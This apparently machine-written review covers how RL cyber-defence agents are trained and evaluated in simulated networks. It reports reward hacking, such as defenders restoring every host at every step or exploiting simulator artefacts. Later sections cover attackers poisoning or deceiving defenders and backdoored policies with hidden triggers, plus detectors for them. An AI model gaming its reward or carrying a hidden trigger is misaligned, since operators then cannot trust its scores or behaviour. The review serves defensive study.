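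The defender's objective also varied. Each task had a goal, which the defender either met or missed, and a metric x, which counted undesirable side effects. One goal was to make the attacker believe it had won when it had only taken over a decoy. The metric for that goal combined the share of steps in which the defender intervened with the share of service events that went wrong. The reward at the end of the episode was

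r = ½e^(−x²) + ½ if the defender met the goal, and ½e^(−x²) if it did not

If the defender intervened in 20 per cent of steps and 10 per cent of service events failed, x would be 0.3. The reward would be 0.96 if the defender met the goal and 0.46 if it didn't. The reward exceeds 0.5 only when the defender meets the goal, and always does then, so serving users well can't make up for a successful attack. The team wrote 43 pairs of goals and metrics, but its experiment on combining them used only six that the defender could learn reasonably well.

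The final tests used networks of 200 hosts. After five million training steps, defenders trained on changing tasks that varied the attacks defended better at the highest difficulty than those trained on one fixed task. The fixed-task defenders kept services running better when there was no attack, which is most of the time on a real network.

One comparison used a denial-of-service attack, in which one machine floods the network with traffic. A defender that had never met this attack in training did better against it than one trained only on it. Molina-Markham and colleagues take this as evidence of generalisation. But the defender trained only on this attack did so at a fixed difficulty, and it may have learned less because the task was hard from the start. The other defender may also have trained on a similar attack, because the list of possible attacks includes floods from many machines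 at once.

A comparison of curricula supports the first of these explanations. How a defender gets to a hard task can matter as much as which tasks it trains on. With the same computing budget, a curriculum that raised the difficulty step by step reached harder tasks than random selection did. Making small changes to tasks without regard to difficulty rarely led to the hardest ones.

### Training against a growing pool of opponents

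A defender with a good average over D can still be vulnerable, because an attacker can choose the method that works best against it, however rarely the designer included that method. Suppose a defender loses 5 points to 99 per cent of attackers and 500 to the rest. Its average loss is only about 10 points, but it will lose 500 every time to an intruder who discovers the weakness.

Self-play is meant to find such weaknesses by training both sides, each against the other's latest version. However, the two sides can cycle through the same strategies. For example, when the defender learns to guard the servers, the attacker switches to the user machines. The defender then learns to guard those but forgets how to guard the servers, so the attacker returns to them. Keeping old opponents in training reduces this forgetting. Even so, *Beyond CAGE* notes that Hammar and Stadler, who had earlier used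 both self-play and pools of opponents, struggled to converge on a best policy against an attacker that adapted.

The double-oracle method also keeps a pool for each side, and it calculates how often to use each member. An oracle, in this sense, is a procedure that finds the best response to a given opponent, and each side has one. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a few defenders and a few attackers.
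2. Play every defender against every attacker and enter the average losses in a table.
3. Solve the game in the table: find the probabilities with which each side should pick its policies so that neither can gain by changing its own.
4. Train a new defender against the attackers' mixture and a new attacker against the defenders' mixture.
5. Add both to the pools and return to step 2. Stop when neither new policy does better than the current solution.

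An invented example shows the calculation. The numbers are the defender's losses, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 5 | 60 |
| Defender B | 40 | 10 |

Always using A risks a loss of 60, and always using B risks 40. If the defender picks A with probability p, its expected loss is 5p + 40(1 − p) against attacker 1 and 60p + 10(1 − p) against attacker 2. Both are about 27.6 when p = 6/17. The attacker cannot raise the expected loss above that figure by switching between its two policies. The attacker's best mixture uses attacker 1 with probability 10/17.

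Now both sides train. Suppose the new defender, C, loses 20 to attacker 1 and 25 to attacker 2. Against the attackers' mixture it loses 22.1 on average, an improvement on 27.6. The new attacker, 3, inflicts 50 on A and 45 on B, an average of 46.8 against the defenders' mixture. If C loses 30 to attacker 3, the table becomes:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 5 | 60 | 50 |
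| Defender B | 40 | 10 | 45 |
| Defender C | 20 | 25 | 30 |

The solution is now for the defender always to use C and the attacker always to use 3, because no other attacker causes C a greater loss and no other defender loses less to attacker 3. The loss rises to 30 because the earlier limit of 27.6 held only against the first two attackers. A third round would train a defender against attacker 3 and an attacker against C.

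The process ends at an equilibrium of the whole game if the number of possible policies is finite and the oracles are perfect. Reinforcement learning is an imperfect oracle, so when it finds no stronger attacker, the training run may simply have been poor. The limit applies only to the average loss, so in the first round the defender could still draw A on the day attacker 2 arrives and lose 60.

### Results in cyber gyms

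In the extended CAGE 2 from the last section, only the attackers trained, while the competition winner's policies stayed fixed. A double-oracle program would then train a defender against those attackers.

Lanier and Vorobeychik carry out the full loop in CyGym. One difficulty is the number of possible actions, because an attacker can aim an exploit at any combination of devices. Their program scores moves against one device at a time, keeps the most promising, picks one for each device and merges the picks into a joint action. This is fast, but it can miss an attack that benefits the attacker only when two particular devices are both compromised. The oracle therefore finds a better response, but not necessarily the best one.

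In the version with a private exploit, the trained defender averaged −32 against the trained attacker, while a defender that acted at random averaged −73. Against an attacker that acted at random, the trained defender scored −24 and the random one −62. The trained defender thus still did better than the random one against an attacker it had not optimised for, though a random attacker is an easy test.

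In the version without a private exploit, the trained attacker did worse than a random one against the fixed routine of weekly scans and monthly resets, earning 840 compared with 1,044. A policy suited to a strong opponent can do badly against a weaker one. The trained attacker also earned slightly more against the trained defender (1,328) than against no defence at all (1,274). This is possible because the game is not zero-sum. The defender also earns points for users' work, so it can do well without reducing the attacker's gains.

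The trained policies' lead over the simple ones is weak evidence of an approximate equilibrium, although Lanier and Vorobeychik treat it as confirmation. In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its policy, and random, inactive and scheduled opponents are not the ones most likely to succeed. A stronger check would freeze the defender, train several new attackers against it from different starting points, and report the most damaging one.

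### Recognising an unfamiliar attacker

Some attackers will fall outside the training, however wide it is. A rule that can only choose between B-line and Meander cannot signal that the attacker is neither. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to do this by comparing the current situation with the training experience and warning when they differ too much. A person or a more cautious policy can then take over.

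One simple design counts, during training, how often each observation follows a given observation and action. In use, it adds up how improbable the recent steps were:

surprise = −Σ log P(observation | previous observation, action)

It warns when the total passes a threshold. This differs from the anomaly detector in CyGym, which learns what normal work looks like before any attack begins. B-line's attack on a server is abnormal but familiar to a defender that has met B-line a million times, while a harmless new program on the network may be entirely unfamiliar.

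RandomMeander shows why the choice of training data matters. For a detector trained only on episodes with Meander, a fresh attack on a cleaned machine would be rare and a strong warning. But B-line returns to machines it has lost, as it did to Ent1 in the episode worked out earlier, so a detector also trained on B-line would have to look at longer sequences to notice anything odd.

Wrecker would be harder to catch, because it takes only steps that the standard attacker also takes, but with different frequencies. Where Wrecker escalates with probability 0.9 and the standard attacker with probability 0.5, each choice to escalate multiplies the odds that the attacker is Wrecker by 1.8. Five such choices multiply the odds by about 19, but by then the attacker may control five hosts. The defender would need even more evidence than this, because it sees alerts rather than the attacker's choices.

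Waiting for more evidence delays the warning, but acting on a single step causes false warnings. If a detector wrongly warns in 1 per cent of steps, and the errors are independent, 63 per cent of 100-step episodes will contain at least one false warning.

A warning also helps only if the fallback performs better than the policy it replaces. In the RandomMeander test, where the attacker was unfamiliar, the second-placed ensemble scored −26.83 and the simple Restore rule scored −175.22. Switching to that rule after a correct warning would have made the defence much worse. A test of such a detector should therefore include the score after the switch, as well as the share of unfamiliar attackers it detects.

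### Who should write the test attacker?

Testing a defender on an attacker held out of training is better than testing it on B-line and Meander again, but the defender may still have been designed with that attacker in mind. In FARLAND's denial-of-service test, the defender had never trained on the attack, but the same team chose what the defender could observe and do. Its observations included counts of failed web, file-transfer and remote-login connections, which a flood of traffic is likely to raise, and its actions included isolating whichever host looked most suspicious. The team knew that the defender would have to stop floods, and this could have helped the defender even though the training data contained no example.

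Shared assumptions can also hide a weakness. If a team believes that attackers always scan before they break in, its defender may depend on scans, and its held-out attacker will probably scan too. The defender can then pass without ever facing an attacker that doesn't scan. RandomMeander has this limitation because it differs from Meander in only one rule.

Wrecker is more independent, because Rice and colleagues designed neither of the defenders they tested. But it uses the same list of actions as the standard attacker, so it can't show how a defender would respond to a technique that CAGE 4 lacks.

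In a stronger test, a separate team would write several attackers without seeing the defender, its observations or its training attackers. The defender's developers would freeze it before seeing the new attackers. The testers would report the score against each attacker, since an average can hide one disastrous result, and compare it with the scores of a do-nothing defender and one trained on that attacker. Each attacker could serve this purpose only once, because after its release other teams could train against it, and a good score would again show only that a defender can handle a familiar script.

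## How can a gym reveal that a defender has learned something unwanted?

A defender can beat every test attacker and still behave in ways that no company would accept. One cause is reward hacking, in which the agent exploits a reward that favours the wrong behaviour, such as switching off every machine to keep malware out or, in an example from *SoK*, locking every account. Another cause is that the agent has learned to rely on a simulator artefact, a feature of the gym that real networks lack. In Yawning Titan, for instance, the defender sees exactly which hosts the attacker holds. Hicks and colleagues call such observations "magic" because no real monitoring tool could reliably supply them.

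The average reward can't reveal either fault, because both help to raise it. Kiely and colleagues wrote of CAGE 2 that an agent which consistently earns more reward than others has learned a more effective policy. That is true only if the reward measures what the network's owner wants. To check, a tester has to measure the agent's behaviour directly, or change the suspect feature of the gym and see whether the score falls sharply.

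### How one penalty changes the ranking

Suppose a gym has one server that staff need, and an episode lasts 30 steps. The attacker moves first in each step. It gains root access at steps 5, 15 and 25, unless it already has root. The defender loses 1 point for each step that ends with the attacker in control, plus a penalty c each time it uses Restore.

A sensible defender waits for an alarm, spends one step confirming it and then restores the server. The attacker therefore holds the server at the end of two steps per break-in, and the defender loses 6 + 3c points in total. A defender that restores the server at every step loses 30c points, because the attacker never holds the server at the end of a step. A passive defender loses 26 points, one for each step from 5 to 30.

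| Penalty per Restore | Constant restorer | Sensible defender | Passive defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | −26 |
| 0.1 | −3 | −6.3 | −26 |
| 1 | −30 | −9 | −26 |
| 10 | −300 | −36 | −26 |

The constant restorer wins if the penalty c is below 0.22, and the passive defender wins if it is above 6.67. CAGE 2's penalty of 1 lies between these limits, but they would change if attacks became more frequent or the server more valuable.

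If each Restore takes the server offline for one step, staff can use it for 27 of the 30 steps under the sensible defender and for none under the constant restorer. A log of the server's availability would show the fault for any value of c.

Gym designers also block some tricks directly. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that CybORG gives the attacker a permanent foothold to prevent trivial defence strategies. Other researchers steer behaviour by changing penalties. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), a language model proposed a much smaller penalty for decoys in Cyberwheel to make the defender more proactive.

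### Comparing rewards by the hosts they protect

A fair comparison of rewards needs a measure that doesn't depend on any of them. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *Less is more?*, introduced one for Yawning Titan. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, then added more rewards and a second gym, MiniCAGE. Their "ground truth" score for each step is

score = max(hosts compromised during the step, hosts compromised at its end)

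If the attacker takes a third host and the defender restores it before the step ends, the score is 3, although the reward counts only two compromised hosts. Lower scores are better. (The 2025 paper gives them as negative numbers.)

In their Yawning Titan experiments, 2 to 50 hosts are arranged in a line. The attacker enters at a fixed host and spreads only from hosts it already holds. It attacks in 90 per cent of steps, always successfully, and does nothing in the rest. The defender can scan the network or restore a host, and in an extended version it can also place decoys. The researchers trained 25 PPO defenders with different random seeds for every combination of reward, network size and turn order, and tested each defender for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table gives the average score with decoys available, across five network sizes.

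| Reward | Rule | Attacker first | Defender first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no host is compromised | 0.90 | 0.27 | 6.91 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if none is, −1 if all are | 0.90 | 0.61 | 4.50 |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised host | 4.13 | 2.98 | 11.75 |
| Complex dense | the same, plus penalties for actions | 5.65 | 3.99 | 13.24 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if all hosts are compromised | 9.31 | 9.01 | 12.54 |

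Sparse rewards are zero in most situations, while dense rewards change with every host gained or lost. When the attacker moves first, the lowest possible average is 0.90 compromised hosts, because the attacker takes a host in 90 per cent of steps before the defender can respond. Defenders trained with the two best rewards reached that average at every network size. With the dense negative reward, the average rose to 12.53 on the 50-host network.

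The two negative rewards gave poor results for different reasons. The sparse one has the wrong aim, because it penalises the defender only when the whole network is compromised. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained on it earned an average reward of 0.0, the best possible, while the attacker held about nine hosts. The dense negative reward does favour a clean network, but its defenders did badly because PPO learned less well from it, and their scores fluctuated far more during training. On ten hosts, subtracting 1 from every sparse positive reward left the results as good or better in both fixed turn orders, so the sparse positive reward's success did not depend on its sign.

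Sparse rewards did not always give the best results. In the 2025 experiments without decoys, the dense reward did better on networks of ten or more hosts when the defender moved first. On 50 hosts, the averages were 8.30 for dense and 12.68 for sparse positive, where lower is better. Because the attacker moved last in each step, the network was clean at the end of at most about 10 per cent of steps, so an agent trained on the sparse positive reward rarely received a reward to learn from. Decoys removed this problem by stopping attacks in advance. With DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, the dense negative reward gave the best average when the defender moved first, even with decoys.

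The action logs show that when the attacker moved first, defenders trained on either of the two best rewards got a perfect score by choosing Restore in all 100 steps, like the constant restorer in the example. This policy makes sense against an attacker that strikes in 90 per cent of steps and never fails, but on a real network it would keep taking healthy machines out of service. The ground truth score doesn't measure this disruption because it counts only compromised hosts.

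### A disputed result in MiniCAGE

In MiniCAGE, which has a more realistic layout, Bates and colleagues compared the sparse positive reward with the standard CAGE 2 reward against the B-line attacker. The sparse positive reward gives +1 for a step only if the attacker is still in the user subnet and has compromised no host (presumably apart from User0, which it always holds). Which reward is better depends on which measure matters most.

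| Measure | Sparse positive | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts compromised per step, average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Hosts compromised per step, worst 5 per cent | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Escalations to root on the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Escalations to root on enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Escalations to root on user machines | 20.64 | 4.20 |
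| Restores per episode | 66 | 86 |
| Restores on enterprise hosts | 3 | 57 |

Defenders trained on the standard reward used Restore in 86 of 100 steps, even though each use carried a penalty of 1. About two thirds of those Restores were on enterprise hosts and only a fifth on user machines. The penalty for one Restore equals the penalty for leaving an intruder on a user machine for ten steps. The reward therefore encourages a defender to neglect user machines and fight the attacker on the servers, even though the attacker needs a user machine to reach them.

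Bates and colleagues consider the sparse policy better aligned with the goals of network security, because the attacker mostly stayed on user machines. However, under this policy the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often, and the worst 5 per cent of results were worse. The averages in the first row are close, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly. They suggest that sacrificing the enterprise hosts may be the best way to protect the operational server, but call this untenable for real defence. A factory that loses money only when production stops might still find that sacrifice acceptable.

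Counts of escalations can also mislead. An attacker that keeps a server for 40 steps escalates once, while one that the defender repeatedly removes may escalate 20 times. The sparse positive defenders lost an average of 1.37 points per step under the standard CAGE 2 scoring rule, and only about 0.69 of that came from Restores and disruptions. If all these figures come from the same runs, the attacker probably held some servers for a long time. A log should therefore record both the number of intrusions and how long each one lasted.

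Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, as long as the agent reaches the rewarded state often enough to learn. This is easy in cyber gyms because episodes start with a clean or nearly clean network. Hicks and colleagues give the same advice, but the two papers share two authors, so this is not independent support.

### Who moves first

Real attackers and defenders don't take turns, but most simulators process one side's action before the other's. *SoK* tested whether defenders rely on this artefact by training them in MiniCAGE with one order and testing them with another. It used the ordinary CAGE 2 score, where zero is perfect.

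| Order in training | Tested with attacker first | Tested with defender first |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 |
| Random | −28.4 | −19.9 |

The collapse to −72.7 probably happened because the defender was acting on older information. If the defender moves first, the observation at the end of each step includes the attacker's latest move, and the defender can respond before the attacker moves again. If the attacker moves first, it makes another move before the defender can respond to that observation. In the earlier fifteen-step episode, the defender removed the intruder from Ent1 just before it could gain root access. With the order reversed, each Remove would come too late. A defender trained with the attacker moving first has learned to cope with this delay, which would explain why it lost so little when the defender moved first.

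Papers differ on whether the attacker or the defender normally acts first in CAGE 2. Bates and colleagues call attacker-first the standard order, while *SoK* gives defender-first as the original, and Le and Stadler also found defender-first in the simulator. A CAGE 2 score means little unless researchers report which order they used.

In the Yawning Titan table, the alternating order changes which side moves first at each step, so the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row. Defenders did worse under this order with all five rewards. Bates and colleagues call the order random, although only the choice of who starts is random. They recommend it as the default for testing because a defender can't count on moving first in a real attack.

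### Two CAGE 2 defenders, action by action

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) looked for wasted actions in two leading competition entries, the winner from Cardiff University and third-placed Mindrake. The official evaluation script records only each side's actions and the total reward. Claypoole and colleagues changed it to record the true state of every host before each defensive action, so that they could see what each action had changed. They ran 9,000 episodes per defender.

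About 56 per cent of the Cardiff defender's actions were Removes, and more than 99 per cent of these achieved nothing. Remove works only where the attacker has ordinary user access, and Removes on such hosts made up just 0.26 per cent of the defender's actions. The defender usually chose Remove when it had no break-in to deal with, whereas Mindrake laid decoys. A useless Remove carries no penalty in CAGE 2, so training gave the agent no reason to avoid it. On a real network, a useless Remove could interrupt somebody's work by stopping processes on a healthy machine.

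The defender's use of Restore shows the opposite fault. Some 65 to 70 per cent of Restores were used on hosts where the attacker had only user access, so Remove would have worked without a penalty. Restore is safer, but a rough calculation suggests that trying Remove first on an enterprise server would lose fewer points on average. Between a fifth and a quarter of successful exploits gave the attacker root access at once. In those cases, a defender that tries Remove first loses 1 point for the extra step and 1 for the Restore that must follow. Its expected loss is therefore 0.4 to 0.5 points, whereas restoring immediately always loses 1. This calculation ignores any progress the attacker makes in the extra step.

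The defenders earned top scores despite these habits. Both generally cleared intrusions within one or two steps, and decoys blocked up to 94 per cent of the exploits that would have given the attacker root access directly.

The scripted attackers wasted moves too. About 40 per cent of their service scans covered hosts they had already scanned, and 40 to 45 per cent of their attempts to escalate privileges targeted hosts where they already had root access. When an exploit failed, they tended to repeat it against the same service. Some of the defenders' success may therefore be due to inefficient opponents.

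Claypoole and colleagues trace other problems to the gym. Repeated exploits against a host that the attacker already controls don't seem to alert the defender, and the scenario assumes that every attack can be detected effectively. They also point to the fixed penalty for Restore and the defender's inability to block an attacker's address, both of which CAGE 4 changed.

### Repeated training runs

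These measurements describe particular trained agents, and the same training program can produce very different ones. On the 50-host network with alternating turns, the 25 defenders trained on the sparse positive-negative reward left an average of 18.04 hosts compromised, but the best of them left only 0.94. A company could reasonably deploy the best one after further testing, but a study that reported only that agent would mislead readers about what the method usually produces.

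*SoK* recommends at least five training runs, and preferably 20 or 50. The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so 20 runs give about half the uncertainty of five. It also recommends showing how the score changes during training. In its own MiniCAGE test, with 20 agents for each of four settings, the agents in two settings were still improving after 2.5 million steps, so a comparison at that point would partly measure which agents had learned faster.

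Few published studies meet these standards. Two reviewers checked each of *SoK*'s 66 papers for 11 problems.

| Problem | Clearly present | Partly present |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had levelled off | 28 | 19 |
| Missing training settings | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 |
| No remedy for information hidden from the agent | 20 | 20 |
| Incomplete description of the task | 4 | 35 |
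| No remedy for changing attackers or networks | 23 | 13 |
| Unclear source of the improvement | 15 | 18 |
| Weak case for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 |
| Overly simple environment | 12 | 15 |
| Incorrect model of the task | 17 | 6 |
| Assumptions that a real deployment can't meet | 10 | 9 |

*SoK*'s figure of 5.8 problems per paper counts partial cases as full ones. The clear cases alone come to about three per paper. Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous cyber defence, and the others cover subjects such as malware and intrusion detection. *SoK* doesn't publish its verdicts on individual papers, so the table can't show how gym studies compare with the rest.

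Comparing a trained agent with a random one that has the same observations and actions is an easy way to test how much of the score comes from the options the designers provided rather than from training. In *SoK*'s experiment on disguising malware, random choices achieved a large part of what trained agents did.

### Faults that a log can miss

Testers can find a fault in a log only if they have recorded the relevant behaviour. The Yawning Titan experiments recorded every Restore but no interrupted work, so they can't show how much harm constant restoring would do. Claypoole and colleagues recorded the state of each host once per step, so they could not always tell which action had caused a change when the attacker and defender acted on the same host in one step.

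The tester also needs a standard for judging the behaviour. Whether 86 Restores in 100 steps are too many depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm each interruption does. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to specify the criteria for success, including how available services must be, before building the gym. A factory might require, for example, that the operational server never stops and that no other machine is offline for more than 5 per cent of the time. Under such limits, the MiniCAGE defenders trained on the sparse positive reward would fail because of the disruptions, no matter how few hosts the attacker held on average.

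Even a complete log covers only what happens during the test. If a defender misbehaves in one episode out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one example. The chance could be zero if the fault depends on a planted trigger that never appears in ordinary episodes.

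## Can a gym test whether an attacker is deceiving the defender?

In cyber defence, "deception" can mean a defender misleading attackers with decoys, such as the fake services in CAGE 2, or an attacker shaping the evidence the defender sees so that the defender makes poor decisions. Many gyms model decoys, but few give the attacker any way to create misleading evidence.

A gym is better than a real network for testing observation deception in one respect, because the tester can compare the true state of every host with what the defender observed. But a test covers only the tricks that its attacker tries.

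### How misleading evidence works

Suppose a defender assigns a 10 per cent probability to an intruder controlling a laptop. In its training, intruders caused bursts of file transfers in 60 per cent of steps and ordinary users in 5 per cent. One burst therefore multiplies the odds of an intruder by 12, raising the probability to 57 per cent. A step without a burst multiplies the odds by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42.

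Suppose an intruder now transfers files no more often than a user does. After five steps without a burst, the defender's estimate that an intruder is present falls from 10 per cent to 0.15 per cent, even though one is. Retraining against this intruder would stop the defender from wrongly lowering its estimate, but would not help it detect the intruder. If intruders and users produce the same observations, no policy can tell them apart, and the defender needs another source of information.

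An attacker can interfere while the defender is learning (poisoning), which can leave a lasting fault in its policy, or when the defender is in use (evasion), by exploiting a weakness the policy already has. A defender that keeps learning after deployment is open to both.

At either stage, the attacker may tamper with the data directly or influence them indirectly through its activity on the network. Early work mostly assumed direct tampering. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker could poison a network defender while seeing only part of the network and having no direct access to the defender's model. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, 2024) tests evasion on an agent that commands troops in a simulated battle.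 Small, hard-to-notice changes to the battlefield data worsened the agent's decisions.

In *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, which introduced FARLAND, Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021) consider indirect influence a more realistic threat than tampering with the defender's observations. Those observations come from logs, databases and traffic records, which cryptography can protect. An attacker able to rewrite all of these would already be so strong that it would hardly need to fool the defender first. But any intruder on a compromised host can transfer files or log in to other machines, and accurate records of that activity can still mislead the defender.

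The distinction is less clear on a machine that the attacker fully controls. Cryptography protects a log entry after the machine has written it, but an attacker with root access can influence what the machine writes. Similarly, a compromised host in FARLAND's emulator can replace real programs with fake ones, so a user's actions fail and the defender observes the failures.

Some training methods guarantee an agent's performance as long as its observations change by no more than a set amount. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes one, and focuses on observations on the grounds that sensor data are easier to tamper with than an agent's actions or parameters. Such a guarantee suits small errors in sensor readings better than attacks on a network, where an intruder that can make ten file transfers can usually make a thousand, so the change in observations may exceed the set amount.

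### FARLAND's experiment

FARLAND's conventional attackers try to steal data or disrupt a service. Its deceptive attacker tries to lower the defender's performance or provoke a particular response, using actions that resemble those of ordinary users. In principle, it works out which observation would mislead the defender most, then which actions on the network would probably produce it.

The published experiment is the simpler one mentioned earlier, in which a data thief mixes user-like actions into its attack. Molina-Markham and colleagues leave the systematic version to future work. Meijer (2024) notes in *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, that FARLAND does not implement the attacker described in Molina-Markham and colleagues' paper.

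The network has ten machines, and the thief is looking for a sensitive file. An episode ends when the thief steals the real file or a fake one, or after 100 steps. The defender can isolate a host or move it to a new or existing fake network. For each host, the defender sees counts of file transfers, web requests, messages, remote logins, scans and failures. The reward favours trapping the thief in a fake network over isolating it, and penalises the defender for isolating or moving a healthy host.

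Molina-Markham and colleagues first trained defenders against a thief that did not take the user-like actions. They tried three algorithms at several learning rates, for about five million steps or 120,000 episodes. Defenders trained with APEX-DQN, a version of DQN, at a learning rate of 0.0001 reached an average reward close to 1, and the thief stole the fake file. Defenders trained with PPO at a learning rate of 0.01 usually let the thief get the real file, even without any deception.

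Molina-Markham and colleagues then used APEX-DQN with the same configuration to train a defender against the deceptive thief. The thief stole the real file in most episodes, and the defender never learned a suitable policy. The paper shows this result as learning curves and doesn't give an exact rate.

The thief behaved this way throughout training, so the experiment tested poisoning. A test of evasion would stop training the defender once it was successful, and only then change the thief's behaviour.

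The extra activity may have misled the defender as intended, but the result has other possible explanations. The activity may have added noise that slowed learning, as more ordinary activity in a busier office would. The counts may also have contained too little information to distinguish the thief from a user.

Two more training runs would help to separate these explanations. In the first, ordinary users would produce the extra activity instead of the thief. If the defender coped with that, noise alone would not explain its failure. In the second, the defender would observe the true state of every host. If it still failed, the cause would probably be the learning algorithm or its settings, because the defender would no longer lack information.

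### Attackers trained to beat one defender

Meijer tested evasion in CAGE 2 by training a defender, freezing it, and then training an attacker against it for two million steps. The attacker could not read the defender's neural network, and it could influence the defender's observations only through the usual moves of a CAGE 2 attacker. The table gives the results of 1,000 episodes for each attacker, each 100 steps long, with simulated users active.

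| Attacker | Defender's average score | Attacker gained root on the operational server | Attacker never disrupted that server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0% | 100% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained against this defender | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

In episodes of 150 steps, the defender kept the trained attacker from disrupting the server only 49.4 per cent of the time.

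At least some of this was deception. The defender tended to react to the latest break-in, so the attacker sometimes attacked a user machine it already held again. While the defender dealt with that machine, the attacker kept its access to a server. But Meijer found it hard to tell whether other seemingly pointless moves were deceptive or just the result of incomplete training. A tester could find out by replaying the attack and making the attacker wait wherever it had made a suspected diversion. If the defender did much better in the replay, that would show the diversions had worked.

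Faults in the gym may also have helped the attacker. Emerson and colleagues found that the original CAGE 2 code hides many break-ins on certain hosts from the defender. An attacker could learn during training to prefer those hosts, and its success would then look like deception but depend on a fault in the simulator.

Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers with a diversion that flooded three hosts in the extended CAGE 2. They also trained attackers without it, against both the CAGE 2 winner and a version of KEEP, the graph-based defender. The table shows the percentage of steps in which each attacker disrupted the operational server. "Gym" attackers learned from the gym's own rewards. "Tree" attackers learned from the behaviour tree's rewards and received information about their current stage.

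| Attacker's moves | Winner, gym | Winner, tree | KEEP, gym | KEEP, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original moves | 3 | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| With flooding | 4 | 61 | 0 | 43 |
| With the stealthy exploit | 7 | 72 | 14 | 71 |
| With both | 24 | 67 | 15 | 63 |

The rewards used to train the attacker mattered as much as its moves. An attacker trained with the tree's rewards disrupted the server in 43 per cent of steps, but a tester who used only the gym's rewards would have concluded that flooding was no threat to KEEP. For the same reason, the two zeros in the first row don't show that KEEP is safe against the original moves.

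Further training against the new attackers restored most of KEEP's defence. When the attacker had both new moves, its share of successful steps fell from 63 per cent to zero, and KEEP's average score rose from −894.1 to −39.7. The retraining also lowered KEEP's score against B-line from −14.9 to −21.2. But KEEP was retrained against the same attackers used in this test, and a real opponent could look for a new weakness in the retrained defender.

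Training a defender to expect the worst can also make it perform worse overall. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024), a defender trained under pessimistic assumptions did worse on average than one trained under optimistic assumptions.

CAGE 4 defenders have similar weaknesses. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) searched for attack programs suited to each of four defenders. These programs worsened the defenders' scores by an average of 628 per cent compared with the standard attacker. The graph-based defender's score, for example, fell from −202 to −2,084. Attackers trained with PPO worsened the scores by only 36 per cent on average, and did less damage than the standard attacker against one defender. But in Cyberwheel the PPO attacker did slightly more damage than the programs found by search, so neither method is reliably the harder test.

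Little of this was deception in the narrow sense. Masukawa and colleagues describe two tactics, avoiding decoys and concentrating on hosts where the attacker already has access, but both are just better ways to attack. To measure deception separately, a tester would have to compare attackers that differ only in the evidence they create.

### Backdoored policies

Somebody with access to a defender's training can plant a weakness on purpose. A backdoored policy behaves normally until a trigger appears in its observations, and then behaves as the person who planted it intended. In the notation used earlier, where J is the return:

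J(backdoored policy, ordinary episodes) ≈ J(clean policy, ordinary episodes)

J(backdoored policy, episodes with the trigger) ≪ J(clean policy, ordinary episodes)

The first line is why an ordinary score cannot reveal a backdoor. The risk applies to anyone who buys a trained defender, or whose training process an insider can alter. On a network, the trigger could be an unusual combination of ordinary events. An intruder who knew the combination could produce it without tampering with any data.

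In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) of the Alan Turing Institute first tested an existing defence against backdoors, a filter that Bharti and colleagues had proposed in 2022. The filter removes features of an observation that do not occur in clean data. In the video game Breakout, it removed an obvious trigger, a white square in the corner of the screen, but not a subtler one, a missing tile in the game's wall. The gap looks like a normal part of the game, although normal play cannot produce it. The filter also took several days to run, longer than the agent's training.

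Vyas and colleagues then examined the policy's neural network. They trained one clean agent and one backdoored agent to cross a small grid with lava in it. The trigger was a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. Without the trigger, both agents succeeded in about 95 per cent of 1,000 episodes, so the backdoor did not show in their scores. But some neurons responded differently when the trigger was visible.

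Their detector needs no examples of the trigger. It records the normal range of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and raises an alarm when too many neurons leave that range. The best version detected 92 per cent of episodes with the trigger and raised a false alarm in 3 per cent of those without it.

If real cases are rare, most alarms will be false, as with the false alerts in CAGE 4. If one episode in 10,000 contains a trigger, the detector will raise about 300 false alarms for every real one. An unfamiliar but harmless program might also push neurons out of their normal range in a cyber gym. Vyas and colleagues did not test a cyber defender, so the detector's error rates in a cyber gym are unknown.

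Other detectors look at behaviour. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) measures how far a running agent's action probabilities drift from normal and limits actions that drift too far. It reports strong detection with one agent or several, and little loss of performance on clean episodes. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) instead trains an opponent to look for moves that set off a backdoor. This suits cyber gyms in principle, since an opponent's moves could be the trigger there too. The paper concedes that the method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argues that their backdoors would be less effective and easier to notice. Vyas and colleagues object that the method needs too much computing power for many users.

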